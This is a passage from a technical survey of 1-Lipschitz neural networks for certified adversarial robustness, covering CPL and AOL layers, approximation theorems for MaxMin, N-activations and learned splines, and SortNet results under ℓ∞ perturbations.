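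Every network in this comparison contains MaxMin, so we can't tell from it whether the ReLU in a CPL is as good as a GNP activation. The results do show that the other layers need not be exactly orthogonal for good certified accuracy at this small radius. The table does not cover larger radii, where lost slope should reduce certified accuracy more.

CPL was also fast to train. Although it applies two convolutions per layer, an epoch took only slightly longer than with ordinary convolutions. With SOC, an epoch took about three times as long as with ordinary convolutions. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL overall but caution that it is sensitive to weight initialization. Their second-smallest CPL network failed with numerical errors on CIFAR-100 during the longer runs.

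Meunier and colleagues successfully trained CPL networks with up to 1,000 layers without normalization, but the deepest networks took a few epochs to start improving and were no more accurate than shallower ones.

### Which functions these networks can represent

Meunier and colleagues left open which functions a stack of CPLs can approximate. A linear step of this kind multiplies the input by a symmetric matrix with singular values of at most 1. A long enough stack of these steps can compute any linear 1-Lipschitz map with a square matrix, contrary to their claim that some are out of reach. The map's matrix has a singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal. U and Vᵀ are products of reflections, and each reflection is an allowed step because it is symmetric and its singular values are all 1. Σ is also an allowed step because the singular values of a 1-Lipschitz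 map are at most 1.

*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* addresses the nonlinear case with two theorems, both for networks with one output on a closed and bounded domain. The residual layers have the form

x − τWᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with ‖W‖ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2.

The first theorem lets the width and depth grow. Its proof follows the lattice argument of Anil and colleagues, with a residual layer that computes MaxMin in place of the activation. To avoid the stacking problem of spectral norms, the proof leaves the first weight matrix unconstrained and admits only networks that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole, a condition that is hard to enforce during training. The theorem does not cover the networks of Meunier and colleagues, which keep the first map's norm at 1.

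The second theorem replaces this condition with explicit constraints and fixes the width at d + 3 for d inputs. The hidden vector has three single entries and a block of d entries. The network measures distances by the largest change in any of the four parts, using Euclidean length for the block. The constraints are:

- The first map sends the input to each part with a spectral norm of at most 1.
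- Between residual layers, an affine map computes each part from all four. The spectral norms of the four matrices that feed one part add up to at most 1.
- The absolute values of the output weights add up to at most 1.
- Each residual layer applies MaxMin to the first two entries, leaves the third alone and may apply any residual step of the form above to the block.

No map in this list can increase the largest change in any entry, so the network is 1-Lipschitz. Its affine maps can still stretch Euclidean length, for example by copying one entry into two places.

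The fixed width works because the block stores a copy of the input. To compute the maximum of three linear functions ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and ℓ₃, the network proceeds as follows:

1. The first map writes ℓ₁(x) and ℓ₂(x) into the first two entries and x into the block.
2. MaxMin sorts the two entries.
3. The next affine map keeps the larger value and overwrites the smaller with ℓ₃(x), which it computes from the stored x.
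4. MaxMin sorts again, and the first entry now holds the maximum.

The third entry stores the largest of the minima found so far, so the network can compute any piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function in its max-min form. A function with more linear pieces requires more layers but no extra width, whereas the networks in the GroupSort proofs compute all the pieces at the start.

The proofs use three properties of ReLU. It can represent the identity, as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and, in a residual step, the maximum and minimum of two numbers. It is also positively homogeneous (ReLU(cx) = c ReLU(x) for c ≥ 0), so nonnegative constant factors can move through the activation. According to the paper, the proofs work for any activation with these properties.

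The theorems require more than the residual term of CPL and SLL, which Brau and colleagues describe as a sufficient condition for such density results. In the proof of the second theorem, the residual step on the block is the identity, and MaxMin provides all the nonlinearity. The theorem therefore shows that ReLU can implement MaxMin inside a residual layer, but not that the wide CPLs in the experiments are universal. It also covers only a single output, and the paper leaves for future work the extension to several outputs, which a classifier with more than two classes needs.

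## Learned splines and the N-activation: a function MaxMin cannot represent

The N-function is a zigzag with only two bends:

N(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ −1/2,

N(x) = −x for −1/2 ≤ x ≤ 1/2,

N(x) = x − 1 for x ≥ 1/2.

The N-activation has slopes 1, −1 and 1, so it is 1-Lipschitz. Prach and Lampert prove in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* that networks with absolute value, ReLU or MaxMin activations cannot represent it on the whole real line if every layer is 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm.

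Neumayer and colleagues compose shifted absolute values into sawtooth functions with 2^m linear pieces, all of slope 1 or −1, so the number of bends is not the obstacle to representing the N-function. However, the two outermost pieces of such a sawtooth slope in opposite directions, while those of the N-function both slope upward.

### The proof on the whole line

The proof starts with absolute value networks and looks at the first activation that bends anything:

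1. Everything before that activation is linear, so its units receive the inputs θx + b, where θ is a vector of length at most 1.
2. Pick a unit t with θₜ ≠ 0. Its input is zero at some point x₀. At x₀ + δ/2 and x₀ − δ/2 the input has the same size and opposite signs, so the unit's output is the same at both points.
3. Unit t therefore adds nothing to the distance between the two output vectors. The other units contribute at most (1 − θₜ²)δ² to the squared distance.
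4. The remaining layers cannot increase distances, so the network f satisfies

|f(x₀ + δ/2) − f(x₀ − δ/2)| ≤ √(1 − θₜ²) · δ.

For the N-function, the difference on the left is δ − 2 once the two points lie on the outer pieces. Its ratio to δ approaches 1 as δ grows, which contradicts the inequality. If θₜ is 0.1, the contradiction appears when the points are about 399 apart.

The result extends to the other activations because each combines an absolute value with the identity. ReLU(x) is (x + |x|)/2, and MaxMin multiplies a pair of units by an orthogonal matrix, takes the absolute value of one of them, and multiplies by a second orthogonal matrix. The same argument applies to leaky ReLU, Householder activations and every other 1-Lipschitz activation with two linear pieces.

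### The bounded interval

The proof gives only a weak constraint when inputs are bounded. On the interval from −3 to 3, the N-function changes by 4 over a distance of 6, so the inequality requires only θₜ² ≤ 5/9.

To support their claim, Prach and Lampert sampled 1,000 points from the interval and trained networks of three dense layers, 40 units wide, for 1,000 epochs. The MaxMin and absolute value networks did not reach a low training error, and the curves they learned differed visibly from the N-function. The networks had only two layers of activations, so the experiment did not test deeper ones.

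A shorter interval poses no difficulty at all. For x ≥ −3/2,

N(x) = | |x + 1/2| − 1 | − 1/2,

so two absolute values compute the function exactly between −3/2 and 3/2.

On the interval from −3 to 3, exact representation is impossible. Suppose that an absolute value network computes N there, and take the last activation layer in which some unit's input changes sign on the interval. Let w(x) be that layer's output. All later units keep their signs, so the rest of the network computes c·w(x) plus a constant, where ‖c‖ ≤ 1. The layers up to w(x) are 1-Lipschitz too, so c·w(x) can have slope 1 or −1 only if w(x) moves exactly along c or against it. This gives

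w(x) = w₀ + N(x) c.

Each unit in the layer therefore outputs a constant plus a multiple of N(x). If a unit's input changes sign, its output is zero at the crossing and never negative. The output is not zero everywhere, so the crossing must be where N reaches its maximum or minimum on the interval. But N reaches those values, 2 and −2, only at the endpoints, and the crossing lies between them. So no unit's input changes sign, and the network is linear, which is a contradiction because N is not. The result carries over to MaxMin and ReLU as before.

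### Approximating the N-function with small folds

MaxMin networks with two units per layer can nevertheless approximate the N-function arbitrarily closely on any bounded interval. As x increases, the values of the two units trace a path in the plane. Before the first activation, this path is a horizontal line. Its left arm is the part for x < −1/2, its right arm is the part for x > 1/2, and its middle is the part between them. Each activation folds the plane along a line. The construction uses n ≥ 2 folds, with a = 180°/n.

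1. Fold along a line through the left end of the middle so that the left arm turns clockwise by a, while everything else stays in place.
2. Fold along the line through the right end of the middle that is parallel to the left arm. This turns the right arm clockwise by 2a.
3. Fold along the line through the left end that is parallel to the right arm. This turns the left arm by a further 2a.
4. Continue alternating until there have been n folds.

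A fold along a line parallel to the other arm never cuts that arm. At the end, the arm that moved last has turned by 180° and lies along the same line as the middle. The other arm has turned by 180° − a. The negative of the first coordinate then has slope −1 on the middle, 1 on the arm that moved last, and cos(a) on the other arm.

On the interval from −3 to 3, the largest error is 2.5 · (1 − cos(a)). With four folds, cos(a) is 0.707 and the largest error is 0.73. It falls to 0.12 with ten folds, 0.03 with twenty and 0.005 with fifty. The first weight matrix is a unit column vector, the last is a unit row vector, and all the others are rotations.

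The construction is consistent with the theorem of Prach and Lampert. One arm always has a slope slightly below 1, so the error grows without limit as the inputs grow. The theorem therefore concerns exact representation and unbounded inputs, and does not limit how well MaxMin networks approximate the N-function on bounded data.

### Three linear regions are enough

A linear spline is a continuous piecewise linear function of one variable. The N-function is a spline with three linear regions, so a network that can use any such spline as an activation can represent it with a single unit.

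Neumayer and colleagues had already proved that three regions are enough in a much more general sense. On a closed and bounded domain, networks with 1-Lipschitz three-region splines can approximate every function that networks with any other elementwise 1-Lipschitz activation can compute. This holds for weights under any p-norm constraint, including the spectral norm.

The main step is to show that every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function g on the line is a composition of 1-Lipschitz functions with at most three regions each. Suppose g rises at first and one of its inner bends is higher than every point before it. The first function copies g up to that bend and then continues with slope 1. The second leaves values below the height of that bend unchanged and reproduces the rest of g above it. Both have fewer regions than g, so the same argument applies to each of them. If g has no suitable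 bend, the proof first reflects part of it using a function with two or three regions.

A network can carry out this composition with identity matrices, which satisfy every norm constraint, between the activations. This requires more depth, because several simple activations replace each complicated one. At a fixed depth, splines with more than three regions may still help.

How splines compare with GroupSort depends on the weight constraint:

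- **Spectral norm at most 1 for every matrix.** Spline networks are at least as expressive as GroupSort networks, because they can reproduce MaxMin exactly and MaxMin layers can reproduce larger sorts. Neumayer and colleagues knew of no result in the other direction.
- **The row constraints of the universality theorem.** GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output, so they can approximate everything that spline networks compute. Whether spline networks are universal there is an open question in the paper.

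The N-function shows that the advantage of splines under the spectral-norm constraint is strict on the whole line.

### Training learned splines

Splines are harder to train than MaxMin because each unit's curve must also be learned. *Deep Neural Networks with Trainable Activations and Controlled Lipschitz Constant* (Aziznejad, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) learns spline activations with a penalty on an upper bound of the network's Lipschitz constant. The penalty discourages a large Lipschitz constant but does not guarantee that it stays below a set limit.

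Ducotterd and colleagues impose the limit exactly. They store each spline's values on a grid of equally spaced points and connect them with straight lines. If the grid spacing is T, the spline is 1-Lipschitz if and only if neighbouring values differ by at most T. Computing an output uses only the two nearest grid values, so the time does not depend on the number of regions.

To enforce the limit, a step named SplineProj takes the differences between neighbours, clips them to the range from −T to T, adds them up again and restores the original mean. Take T = 1 and the values (0, 0.5, 2.5, 2):

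1. The differences are (0.5, 2, −0.5).
2. Clipping changes them to (0.5, 1, −0.5).
3. Adding them up from zero gives (0, 0.5, 1.5, 1), with mean 0.75.
4. Adding 0.5 to every value restores the original mean of 1.25 and gives (0.5, 1, 2, 1.5).

An earlier method divided the whole spline by its steepest slope after each training step. Here that would halve all the slopes, including the two already within the limit, while SplineProj reduces only the steep one. Training also backpropagates through SplineProj, so the stored values need no constraint.

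Training the splines requires several further measures:

- **A penalty on bends.** The loss includes the sum of the absolute slope changes of every spline, which favours splines with few regions. Ducotterd and colleagues prove that the training problem with this penalty always has a solution, and that some solution uses linear splines with at most M − 2 bends per unit for M training points.
- **A learned scale.** Each spline σ(x) becomes σ(αx)/α with a trainable α. This stretches the curve horizontally and vertically by the same factor, so the slopes stay the same.
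- **Three learning rates.** If the weights use the rate η, the scales use η/4 and the spline values η/40.
- **A suitable start.** Depending on the task, the splines begin as ReLU, the absolute value, MaxMin or the identity.

The gain from splines varied with the task. When fitting functions of one variable, spline networks with four layers of width 10 consistently had lower errors than larger networks with other activations. For image generators trained on MNIST with a 1-Lipschitz critic, splines had the highest inception score (a measure of how recognisable and varied the images are), at 2.38 against 2.19 for the absolute value, 2.17 for GroupSort and 1.88 for ReLU. The spline and GroupSort networks' estimates of Wasserstein distances on MNIST differed by at most 0.004.

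In the denoising experiments, the networks needed little of the splines' flexibility. Each spline had 50 regions available, but without the penalty on bends, units used only eight or nine on average. A moderate penalty reduced the average to between 1.07 and 1.44, so most units were linear, and denoising was no worse. Each of these networks still had at least one unit with three or more regions.

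### The N-activation

The N-activation is a spline with three regions whose slopes are fixed at 1, −1 and 1, so that training only has to place the two bends:

N(x; θ₁, θ₂) = x − 2θ_min for x ≤ θ_min,

N(x; θ₁, θ₂) = −x for θ_min ≤ x ≤ θ_max,

N(x; θ₁, θ₂) = x − 2θ_max for x ≥ θ_max.

Here θ_min and θ_max are the smaller and larger of the learned parameters θ₁ and θ₂. With bends at −1/2 and 1/2, the activation is the N-function. It becomes the identity when both parameters are zero, and the absolute value when θ₂ = 0 and θ₁ goes to −∞. Its slope is 1 or −1 for any choice of parameters, so it preserves the gradient norm.

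Prach and Lampert prove that a network of width 2 with N-activations as its only nonlinearity can exactly represent any 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function of one variable. For a function with k bends, the network has k + 5 linear layers and 3k/2 + 5 N-activations, and all its layers are 1-Lipschitz.

The proof first builds increasing functions, starting from the identity and changing the slope of one piece at a time. To give the piece between t₁ and t₂ a slope s between 0 and 1, choose α and β with α² + β² = 1 and α² − β² = s, and compute

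α²x + β N(βx; βt₁, βt₂).

The slope is α² + β² = 1 outside the piece and α² − β² = s inside it. Both weight vectors are (α, β), which has length 1. When s = 0 and the bends are at −1/2 and 1/2, the formula is (x + N(x))/2. This is soft thresholding, which constrained ReLU networks cannot represent.

For functions that also fall, the proof reflects the part between the highest peak and the lowest valley after it. This removes two turning points, and one N-activation reverses the reflection. Repeating this reduces every case to an increasing function. Up to three absolute values then adjust the slopes at the far ends.

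### Whether MaxMin networks are universal under the spectral norm

This theorem and the folding construction together imply that MaxMin networks with spectral-norm constraints can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function of one input on a bounded interval. Connecting sampled values with straight lines approximates any such function, and a network of N-activations represents the result exactly. The folding construction works for bends any distance apart, so a small MaxMin network can replace each N-activation with an error as small as desired. Because all the layers are 1-Lipschitz, the total error is at most the sum of these errors.

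The same replacement works inside networks with many inputs, because each spline acts on a single number and the replacements can be placed side by side in block-diagonal matrices. By the theorem of Neumayer and colleagues, MaxMin networks can then approximate, on bounded domains, any function computed by a spectrally constrained network with elementwise 1-Lipschitz activations. This supplies the missing direction of their comparison with GroupSort, though only for approximation.

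No one appears to have determined whether any of these networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function of several inputs. Neumayer and colleagues described the problem as very challenging. The theorems in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* do not settle it because they assume different constraints. In 2026, Han and colleagues still relied on the maximum norm for their GroupSort approximation result.

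Brau and colleagues state that universality results exist only for functions with a single output and that, to the best of their knowledge, the general case is unknown. One can use a separate 1-Lipschitz network for each output, but the combined Euclidean Lipschitz constant can then be as large as the square root of the number of outputs, about 3.2 for ten classes.

### Almost-orthogonal layers

Prach and Lampert tested the N-activation with three types of layer: CPL, SOC and their own almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layers (AOL). An AOL layer takes an unconstrained matrix P and computes PDx + b, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries

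Dᵢᵢ = ( Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ )^(−1/2).

The sum runs over the absolute inner products of column i of P with all the columns, including itself. To see why the layer is 1-Lipschitz, let y = Dx. Then

‖Py‖² ≤ Σᵢⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ |yᵢ||yⱼ| ≤ Σᵢⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ (yᵢ² + yⱼ²)/2 = Σᵢ yᵢ²/Dᵢᵢ² = ‖x‖².

The second step uses 2|yᵢ||yⱼ| ≤ yᵢ² + yⱼ², and the third uses the symmetry of PᵀP. The bound needs neither the power method nor a matrix inversion.

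If the columns of P are perpendicular, D scales each to length 1 and the layer preserves every length. Otherwise, the layer shrinks some vectors. For example, for the columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both sums are 1.6, and the singular values of PD are 1 and 0.5.

### Nine comparisons with MaxMin

For the classification test, Prach and Lampert trained convolutional networks with each of the three layer types on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet for 1,000 epochs. The loss offset was 2√2·ε with ε = 36/255, the margin needed to certify a radius of 2ε. They tuned one learning rate per layer type on CIFAR-10 and reused it on the other datasets. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

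| Dataset | Layer | MaxMin, 36/255 | N-activation, 36/255 | Change | MaxMin, 108/255 | N-activation, 108/255 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 60.6 | 60.7 | +0.1 | 34.1 | 34.7 | +0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CPL | 62.2 | 63.0 | +0.8 | 35.2 | 35.6 | +0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | SOC | 62.3 | 62.2 | −0.1 | 36.0 | 36.7 | +0.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | AOL | 30.4 | 30.6 | +0.2 | 14.0 | 14.1 | +0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | CPL | 31.1 | 31.2 | +0.1 | 14.3 | 14.8 | +0.5 |
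| CIFAR-100 | SOC | 31.2 | 30.6 | −0.6 | 14.3 | 14.4 | +0.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | AOL | 20.8 | 20.9 | +0.1 | 9.0 | 9.1 | +0.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | CPL | 19.0 | 19.3 | +0.3 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | SOC | 17.2 | 18.1 | +0.9 | 6.9 | 7.1 | +0.2 |

At 36/255, the N-activation is ahead in seven of the nine settings, and the average gain is 0.2 points, or 20 images in a CIFAR test set of 10,000. The paper gives one figure per setting and no measure of variation between runs, so a single difference of this size means little.

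Results at 108/255 are more consistent, with eight gains and one tie, though the average gain is still only 0.3 points. Both losses at 36/255 occur with SOC layers, so Prach and Lampert suggest that the best activation may depend on the layer type.

### Initialization and the learning rate

The starting values of θ₁ and θ₂ matter far more than the choice between the two activations. Prach and Lampert compared three starting points on CIFAR-10:

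- **Like MaxMin.** In each pair of channels, one starts as the absolute value (θ₁ = −100, θ₂ = 0) and the other as the identity. Up to rotations, the network begins as a MaxMin network. The nine comparisons above use this start.
- **Identity.** All parameters start at zero.
- **Random.** θ₁ starts at a negative value and θ₂ at a positive one, with sizes drawn between 0.00001 and 1 on a logarithmic scale.

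| Start | AOL, 36/255 | AOL, 108/255 | CPL, 36/255 | CPL, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like MaxMin | 60.7 | 34.7 | 63.0 | 35.6 |
| Identity | 51.2 | 24.4 | 63.0 | 36.2 |
| Random | 56.8 | 29.1 | 59.9 | 32.3 |

AOL networks that start from the identity lose 9.5 points at radius 36/255. They are linear at first and become nonlinear only as the bends move apart during training. CPL networks avoid this problem because each layer contains a ReLU. For them, the identity start is slightly better at the larger radius. The random start is worse than the MaxMin-like one with both layer types.

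The bends also need a lower learning rate than the weights. Using the same rate for both reduced accuracy, so Prach and Lampert rescaled the activation's parameters by a factor of 1/10. In plain gradient descent, this rescaling makes the bends move 100 times more slowly, because the factor reduces both the gradient and the effect of each step. Rescaling is simpler than the three learning rates and extra loss term of Ducotterd and colleagues, but MaxMin needs no such adjustment.

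### Why more expressive power barely helped

Prach and Lampert hoped that a more expressive network would reach lower training loss and therefore higher certified accuracy. They conclude that 1-Lipschitz networks may have other fundamental restrictions and that the missing expressiveness is not that important in practice. The paper reports only test accuracy, so it does not show whether the N-activation improved the fit to the training images.

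The folding construction supports this conclusion. Pixel values are bounded, and on bounded inputs MaxMin networks can approximate any function that an N-activation network computes, though they may need more layers. The classifiers in the test had more than two dozen activation layers, whereas the networks that failed to fit the N-function had two.

The MaxMin-like initialization may also have kept the two kinds of network similar. A bend at −100 receives a gradient only from inputs below −100. A CIFAR image with values between 0 and 1 has Euclidean norm at most √3072 ≈ 55, and 1-Lipschitz layers without biases cannot increase it. So unless the biases grew very large, the units that started as absolute values kept only one active bend, and at most half of the units could turn into a zigzag.

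Another limit applies whatever the activation. Prach and Lampert cite a 2023 result that some data distributions have a simple robust classifier, but any classifier that relies on 1-Lipschitz scores must fit a much more complicated function with many more bends. The distance to a simple decision boundary can itself be complicated. For example, the distance to a curved boundary has a bend wherever two parts of the boundary are equally close.

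## SortNet: sorting activations when perturbations are measured in ℓ∞

An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can change every input value by up to ε. Changing each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255, a common test size, gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, about twelve times the usual Euclidean test radius of 36/255. Euclidean certificates therefore guarantee little against such perturbations. *BRONet*, an orthogonal network from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), has a certified accuracy of 70.6 per cent on CIFAR-10 at Euclidean radius 36/255, but its accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255 is 21.0 per cent.

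An ℓ∞ certificate needs a network that is 1-Lipschitz when input and output changes are both measured by the largest change in any coordinate. A prediction with margin M then has a certified radius of M/2, or M/(2K) if the Lipschitz constant is K.

### Permutations fit this norm, rotations do not

A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ if its ∞-norm (its largest absolute row sum) is at most 1. Orthogonal matrices can violate this. For example, (1/√2)·[1 1; 1 −1] maps (1, 1) to (√2, 0), which increases the ℓ∞ norm from 1 to √2. The only square matrices that preserve the ℓ∞ norm of every vector are permutation matrices, with or without sign changes.

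Sorting is also 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. If x and y differ by at most t in every coordinate, then each coordinate of x is at most the matching coordinate of y plus t. Sorting both sides preserves this inequality. The same argument with x and y exchanged gives the reverse bound, so the sorted vectors also differ by at most t in every coordinate.

MaxMin, its mirror image, and folds along or across the axes are the only Householder activations on a pair that are 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. At an angle of 120°, the reflection has a row whose absolute values sum to 0.5 + 0.866 = 1.37, so it can increase the largest coordinate of a perturbation.

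The slope of a single-output function in ℓ∞ is the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries (the ℓ1 norm), because the worst perturbation moves every input by ε in the direction that raises the output. A permutation only reorders these entries, so it preserves this sum too.

### MaxMin against ReLU on MNIST in 2019

Anil and colleagues tested the activation in this setting on MNIST. They constrained the ∞-norm of the weights, allowed a Lipschitz constant of K = 1,000 and trained with a multi-class hinge loss,

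Σ max(0, κ − (y_t − yᵢ)),

where y_t is the score of the correct class and the sum runs over the others. The target margin κ was 1,000a, with a equal to 0.1 or 0.3.

The MaxMin networks had higher clean accuracy, larger margins and better robustness to attacks than the ReLU networks. At large perturbations they also beat networks of the same architecture trained on adversarial examples, although Anil and colleagues expected a larger convolutional network to narrow that gap.

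The paper's certificate requires a margin above Kε/2, but the correct threshold is 2Kε. For example, the two scores x and −x have K = 1. At x = 0.3 the margin is 0.6, and moving x by 0.3 closes it, but the published condition would allow any movement below 1.2. The paper describes its certified accuracy curves with a threshold of Kε, which proves robustness only up to ε/2. By the correct rule, an image that just reaches the target for a = 0.3 has a certified radius of 0.15.

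*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) lists the MaxMin network at 97.0 per cent clean accuracy, with certified accuracy of 79.0 per cent at ε = 0.1 and 2.0 per cent at ε = 0.3. If these figures come from the 2019 curves, they may be too high. MaxMin improved on ReLU but was far from solving the problem at ε = 0.3.

### Two inputs and a logical OR

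Zhang and colleagues use Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, to explain the difficulty. The function OR returns 1 if at least one input is 1. Its continuous counterpart, max(x₁, x₂), is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. No network, whatever its size, can approximate this function closely if the weight matrices have ∞-norm at most 1 and the activations are elementwise and 1-Lipschitz.

To see why, move the input from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and separately from (0, 0) to (0, 1):

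1. A first-layer unit with weights w₁ and w₂ changes by w₁ in the first move and by w₂ in the second. Since |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ 1, the sizes of the two changes add up to at most 1.
2. The activation acts on each unit separately and is 1-Lipschitz, so it cannot enlarge either change.
3. A unit in the next layer is a weighted sum of these units, and its absolute weights add up to at most 1. Its two changes therefore also add up to at most 1, and the same holds in every later layer.

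The maximum changes by 1 in both moves, so its changes total 2. If the network differed from the maximum by less than 1/4 at all three points, each of its changes would exceed 1/2 and their total would exceed 1. The network's error is therefore at least 1/4 at one or more of them.

With d inputs, the total of 1 is split among d such moves, so the error is at least 1/2 − 1/(2d). A constant output of 1/2 has an error of at most 1/2 on the unit cube, so when d is large, a network can hardly improve on it.

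The same count limits classifiers. The OR function labels (0, 0) as 0 and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) as 1. These points are all at ℓ∞ distance 1 from each other, so a 1-Lipschitz classifier that compares distances to the nearest example of each class certifies radius 1/2 at every point. For at least one of them, a constrained elementwise network certifies a radius of at most 1/4. For d inputs the limit is 1/(2d), or about 0.0006 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Zhang and colleagues prove the limit for every non-constant Boolean function that depends only on the number of ones. They point out that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, but the theorem concerns a constructed dataset and does not bound accuracy on MNIST.

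### Why preserving the gradient is not enough

Anil and colleagues' theorem is about ReLU, but the Boolean argument also covers the absolute value, even though that activation preserves the gradient norm. The obstacle is the weight constraint. Under a spectral-norm constraint, the earlier MaxMin construction computes max(x₁, x₂) from the sum of the inputs and the absolute value of their difference. Under an ∞-norm constraint, the rows for the sum and the difference can be at most (1/2, 1/2) and (1/2, −1/2). The output weights would then have to be (1, 1), whose absolute sum of 2 exceeds the limit of 1.

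This answers part of a question that Neumayer and colleagues left open. Under ∞-norm constraints, networks with learned splines are not universal. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not carry over to Euclidean networks.

### Order statistics and the depth of MaxMin networks

The k-th order statistic of a vector is its k-th largest value, so the first is the maximum and the last is the minimum. On inputs of 0 and 1, the k-th order statistic equals 1 exactly when at least k inputs are 1, so it generalizes OR and AND. By the sorting argument above, every order statistic is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞.

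MaxMin avoids the Boolean limit because it combines two units, each with its own total of 1. If the pair is (x₁, x₂), the larger value changes by 1 in both moves. One MaxMin layer can thus double the total, and a network with M weight matrices can raise it to at most 2^(M−1). The maximum of d inputs needs a total of d. Zhang and colleagues use this to show that the error for any order statistic is at least

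1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d

somewhere on the unit cube. With 784 inputs and four weight matrices, that is 0.495.

The universality theorem for MaxMin under row constraints remains true because the depth can grow. Order statistics need only a depth proportional to log d. Some Boolean functions need a depth proportional to d, because a MaxMin network on Boolean inputs can compute no more than a circuit of two-input logic gates, and most Boolean functions need exponentially many gates.

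Earlier experiments used at most four layers, partly because deeper MaxMin networks were hard to train. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 2.0 per cent on MNIST to this. The theorem supports that explanation but does not prove it, because a digit classifier does not have to compute an order statistic of all its pixels.

### Distance neurons

*Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) introduced a different kind of unit, which computes a distance instead of a weighted sum:

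y = maxᵢ |xᵢ − wᵢ| + b.

No unit's output changes by more than the largest change in any coordinate of its input, so a layer of these units is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞. The layer need not be 1-Lipschitz in Euclidean distance, because an input change of size ε can move two identical units by ε each, which moves their joint output by √2·ε.

The unit can compute a maximum. For example, with inputs 0.2 and 0.7, weights of −1 and bias −1, it returns max(1.2, 1.7) − 1 = 0.7. Zhang and colleagues prove that two layers can represent every Boolean function and, on a bounded domain, every order statistic. Their two-layer construction for the median needs exponentially many units, but a deeper network needs far fewer.

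The first ℓ∞-distance network certified 33.30 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) raised this to 40.06 per cent with a better training strategy.

### The SortNet layer

SortNet combines sorting, weighted sums and elementwise activations in one unit. Unit k computes

yₖ = wₖ · sort(σ(x + bₖ)), where the absolute entries of wₖ add up to at most 1.

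Here bₖ is a vector of biases, σ is an elementwise 1-Lipschitz activation and the sort is in descending order. Each step is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, so the layer is too. Each unit has its own bias vector, so different units can put the same inputs in different orders, whereas the units of a GroupSort group share one sort.

Two earlier architectures are special cases:

- **GroupSort.** Let σ be the identity and choose biases that push the groups far apart, as in the construction by which FullSort reproduces MaxMin. The sort then keeps each group together, and wₖ serves as a row of the next weight matrix. In the first layer, widely spaced biases fix the order of the inputs, so the sort has no effect.
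- **ℓ∞-distance networks.** Let σ be the absolute value, set wₖ = (1, 0, …, 0) and use the negatives of the distance weights as biases. The unit then returns the largest |xᵢ − wᵢ|.

### Training without a sort

Sorting thousands of values separately for each of thousands of units would take too long. Zhang and colleagues therefore fix the weights as a geometric series, wᵢ = (1 − ρ)ρ^(i−1), with ρ between 0 and 1. If the values are not negative, the weighted sum equals the expected maximum of those that remain after randomly dropping each value with probability ρ.

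For example, let x = (0.2, −0.5, 0.4), b = (0.1, 0, −0.6) and ρ = 1/2, with the absolute value as σ. Adding the biases and taking absolute values gives (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), which sorts to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). The weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so the output is 0.35. In the random procedure, the maximum is 0.5 with probability 1/2, 0.3 with probability 1/4 (when 0.3 survives and 0.5 does not), and 0.2 with probability 1/8, so the average is also 0.35.

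Training can then take the maximum over a random selection of entries, much like dropout, which switches off random units. When two such layers follow each other, skipping the dropped units in both reduces the computation to about (1 − ρ)² of the full amount. Setting ρ = 0 gives the ℓ∞-distance unit, in which only the largest entry receives a gradient. A positive ρ spreads the gradient over several entries, whose weights still add up to almost 1.

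Zhang and colleagues choose ρ by validation, so training adjusts only the biases. The practical SortNet thus contains ℓ∞-distance networks but not GroupSort networks, which need free weights. Its results support the use of order statistics in general and GroupSort only indirectly.

### Results in 2022

The main alternative was interval bound propagation (IBP), which works with ordinary ReLU networks. IBP gives every unit an interval of possible values and passes the intervals through the network. A linear layer with weights W turns the vector r of interval half-widths into |W|r. If the absolute row sums of W are at most 1, the largest half-width never grows. In an unconstrained network the intervals can widen at every layer, so training includes a worst-case loss that keeps them narrow. CROWN-IBP adds tighter linear bounds.

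The SortNet models had fully connected layers, mostly 5,120 units wide. For the larger datasets, Zhang and colleagues put a small ordinary network on top and certified that part with IBP. The table gives SortNet's accuracies in per cent, alongside those of the best ℓ∞-distance network and the best IBP-type method in the paper's comparison.

| Dataset | ε | SortNet, clean | SortNet, certified | ℓ∞-distance network, certified | IBP type, certified |
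|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.01 | 98.14 | 97.95 | 97.95 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.46 | 93.40 | 93.20 | 93.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.12 | 53.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 54.84 | 40.39 | 40.06 | 34.97 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | 25.69 | 18.18 | 16.31 | 17.64 |
| ImageNet, 64 by 64 pixels | 1/255 | 14.79 | 9.54 | – | 8.73 |

COLT, which proves robustness by integer programming, certified 60.5 per cent of images on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, more than SortNet. But it took about 100,000 seconds to certify the test set, compared with 8 seconds for SortNet.

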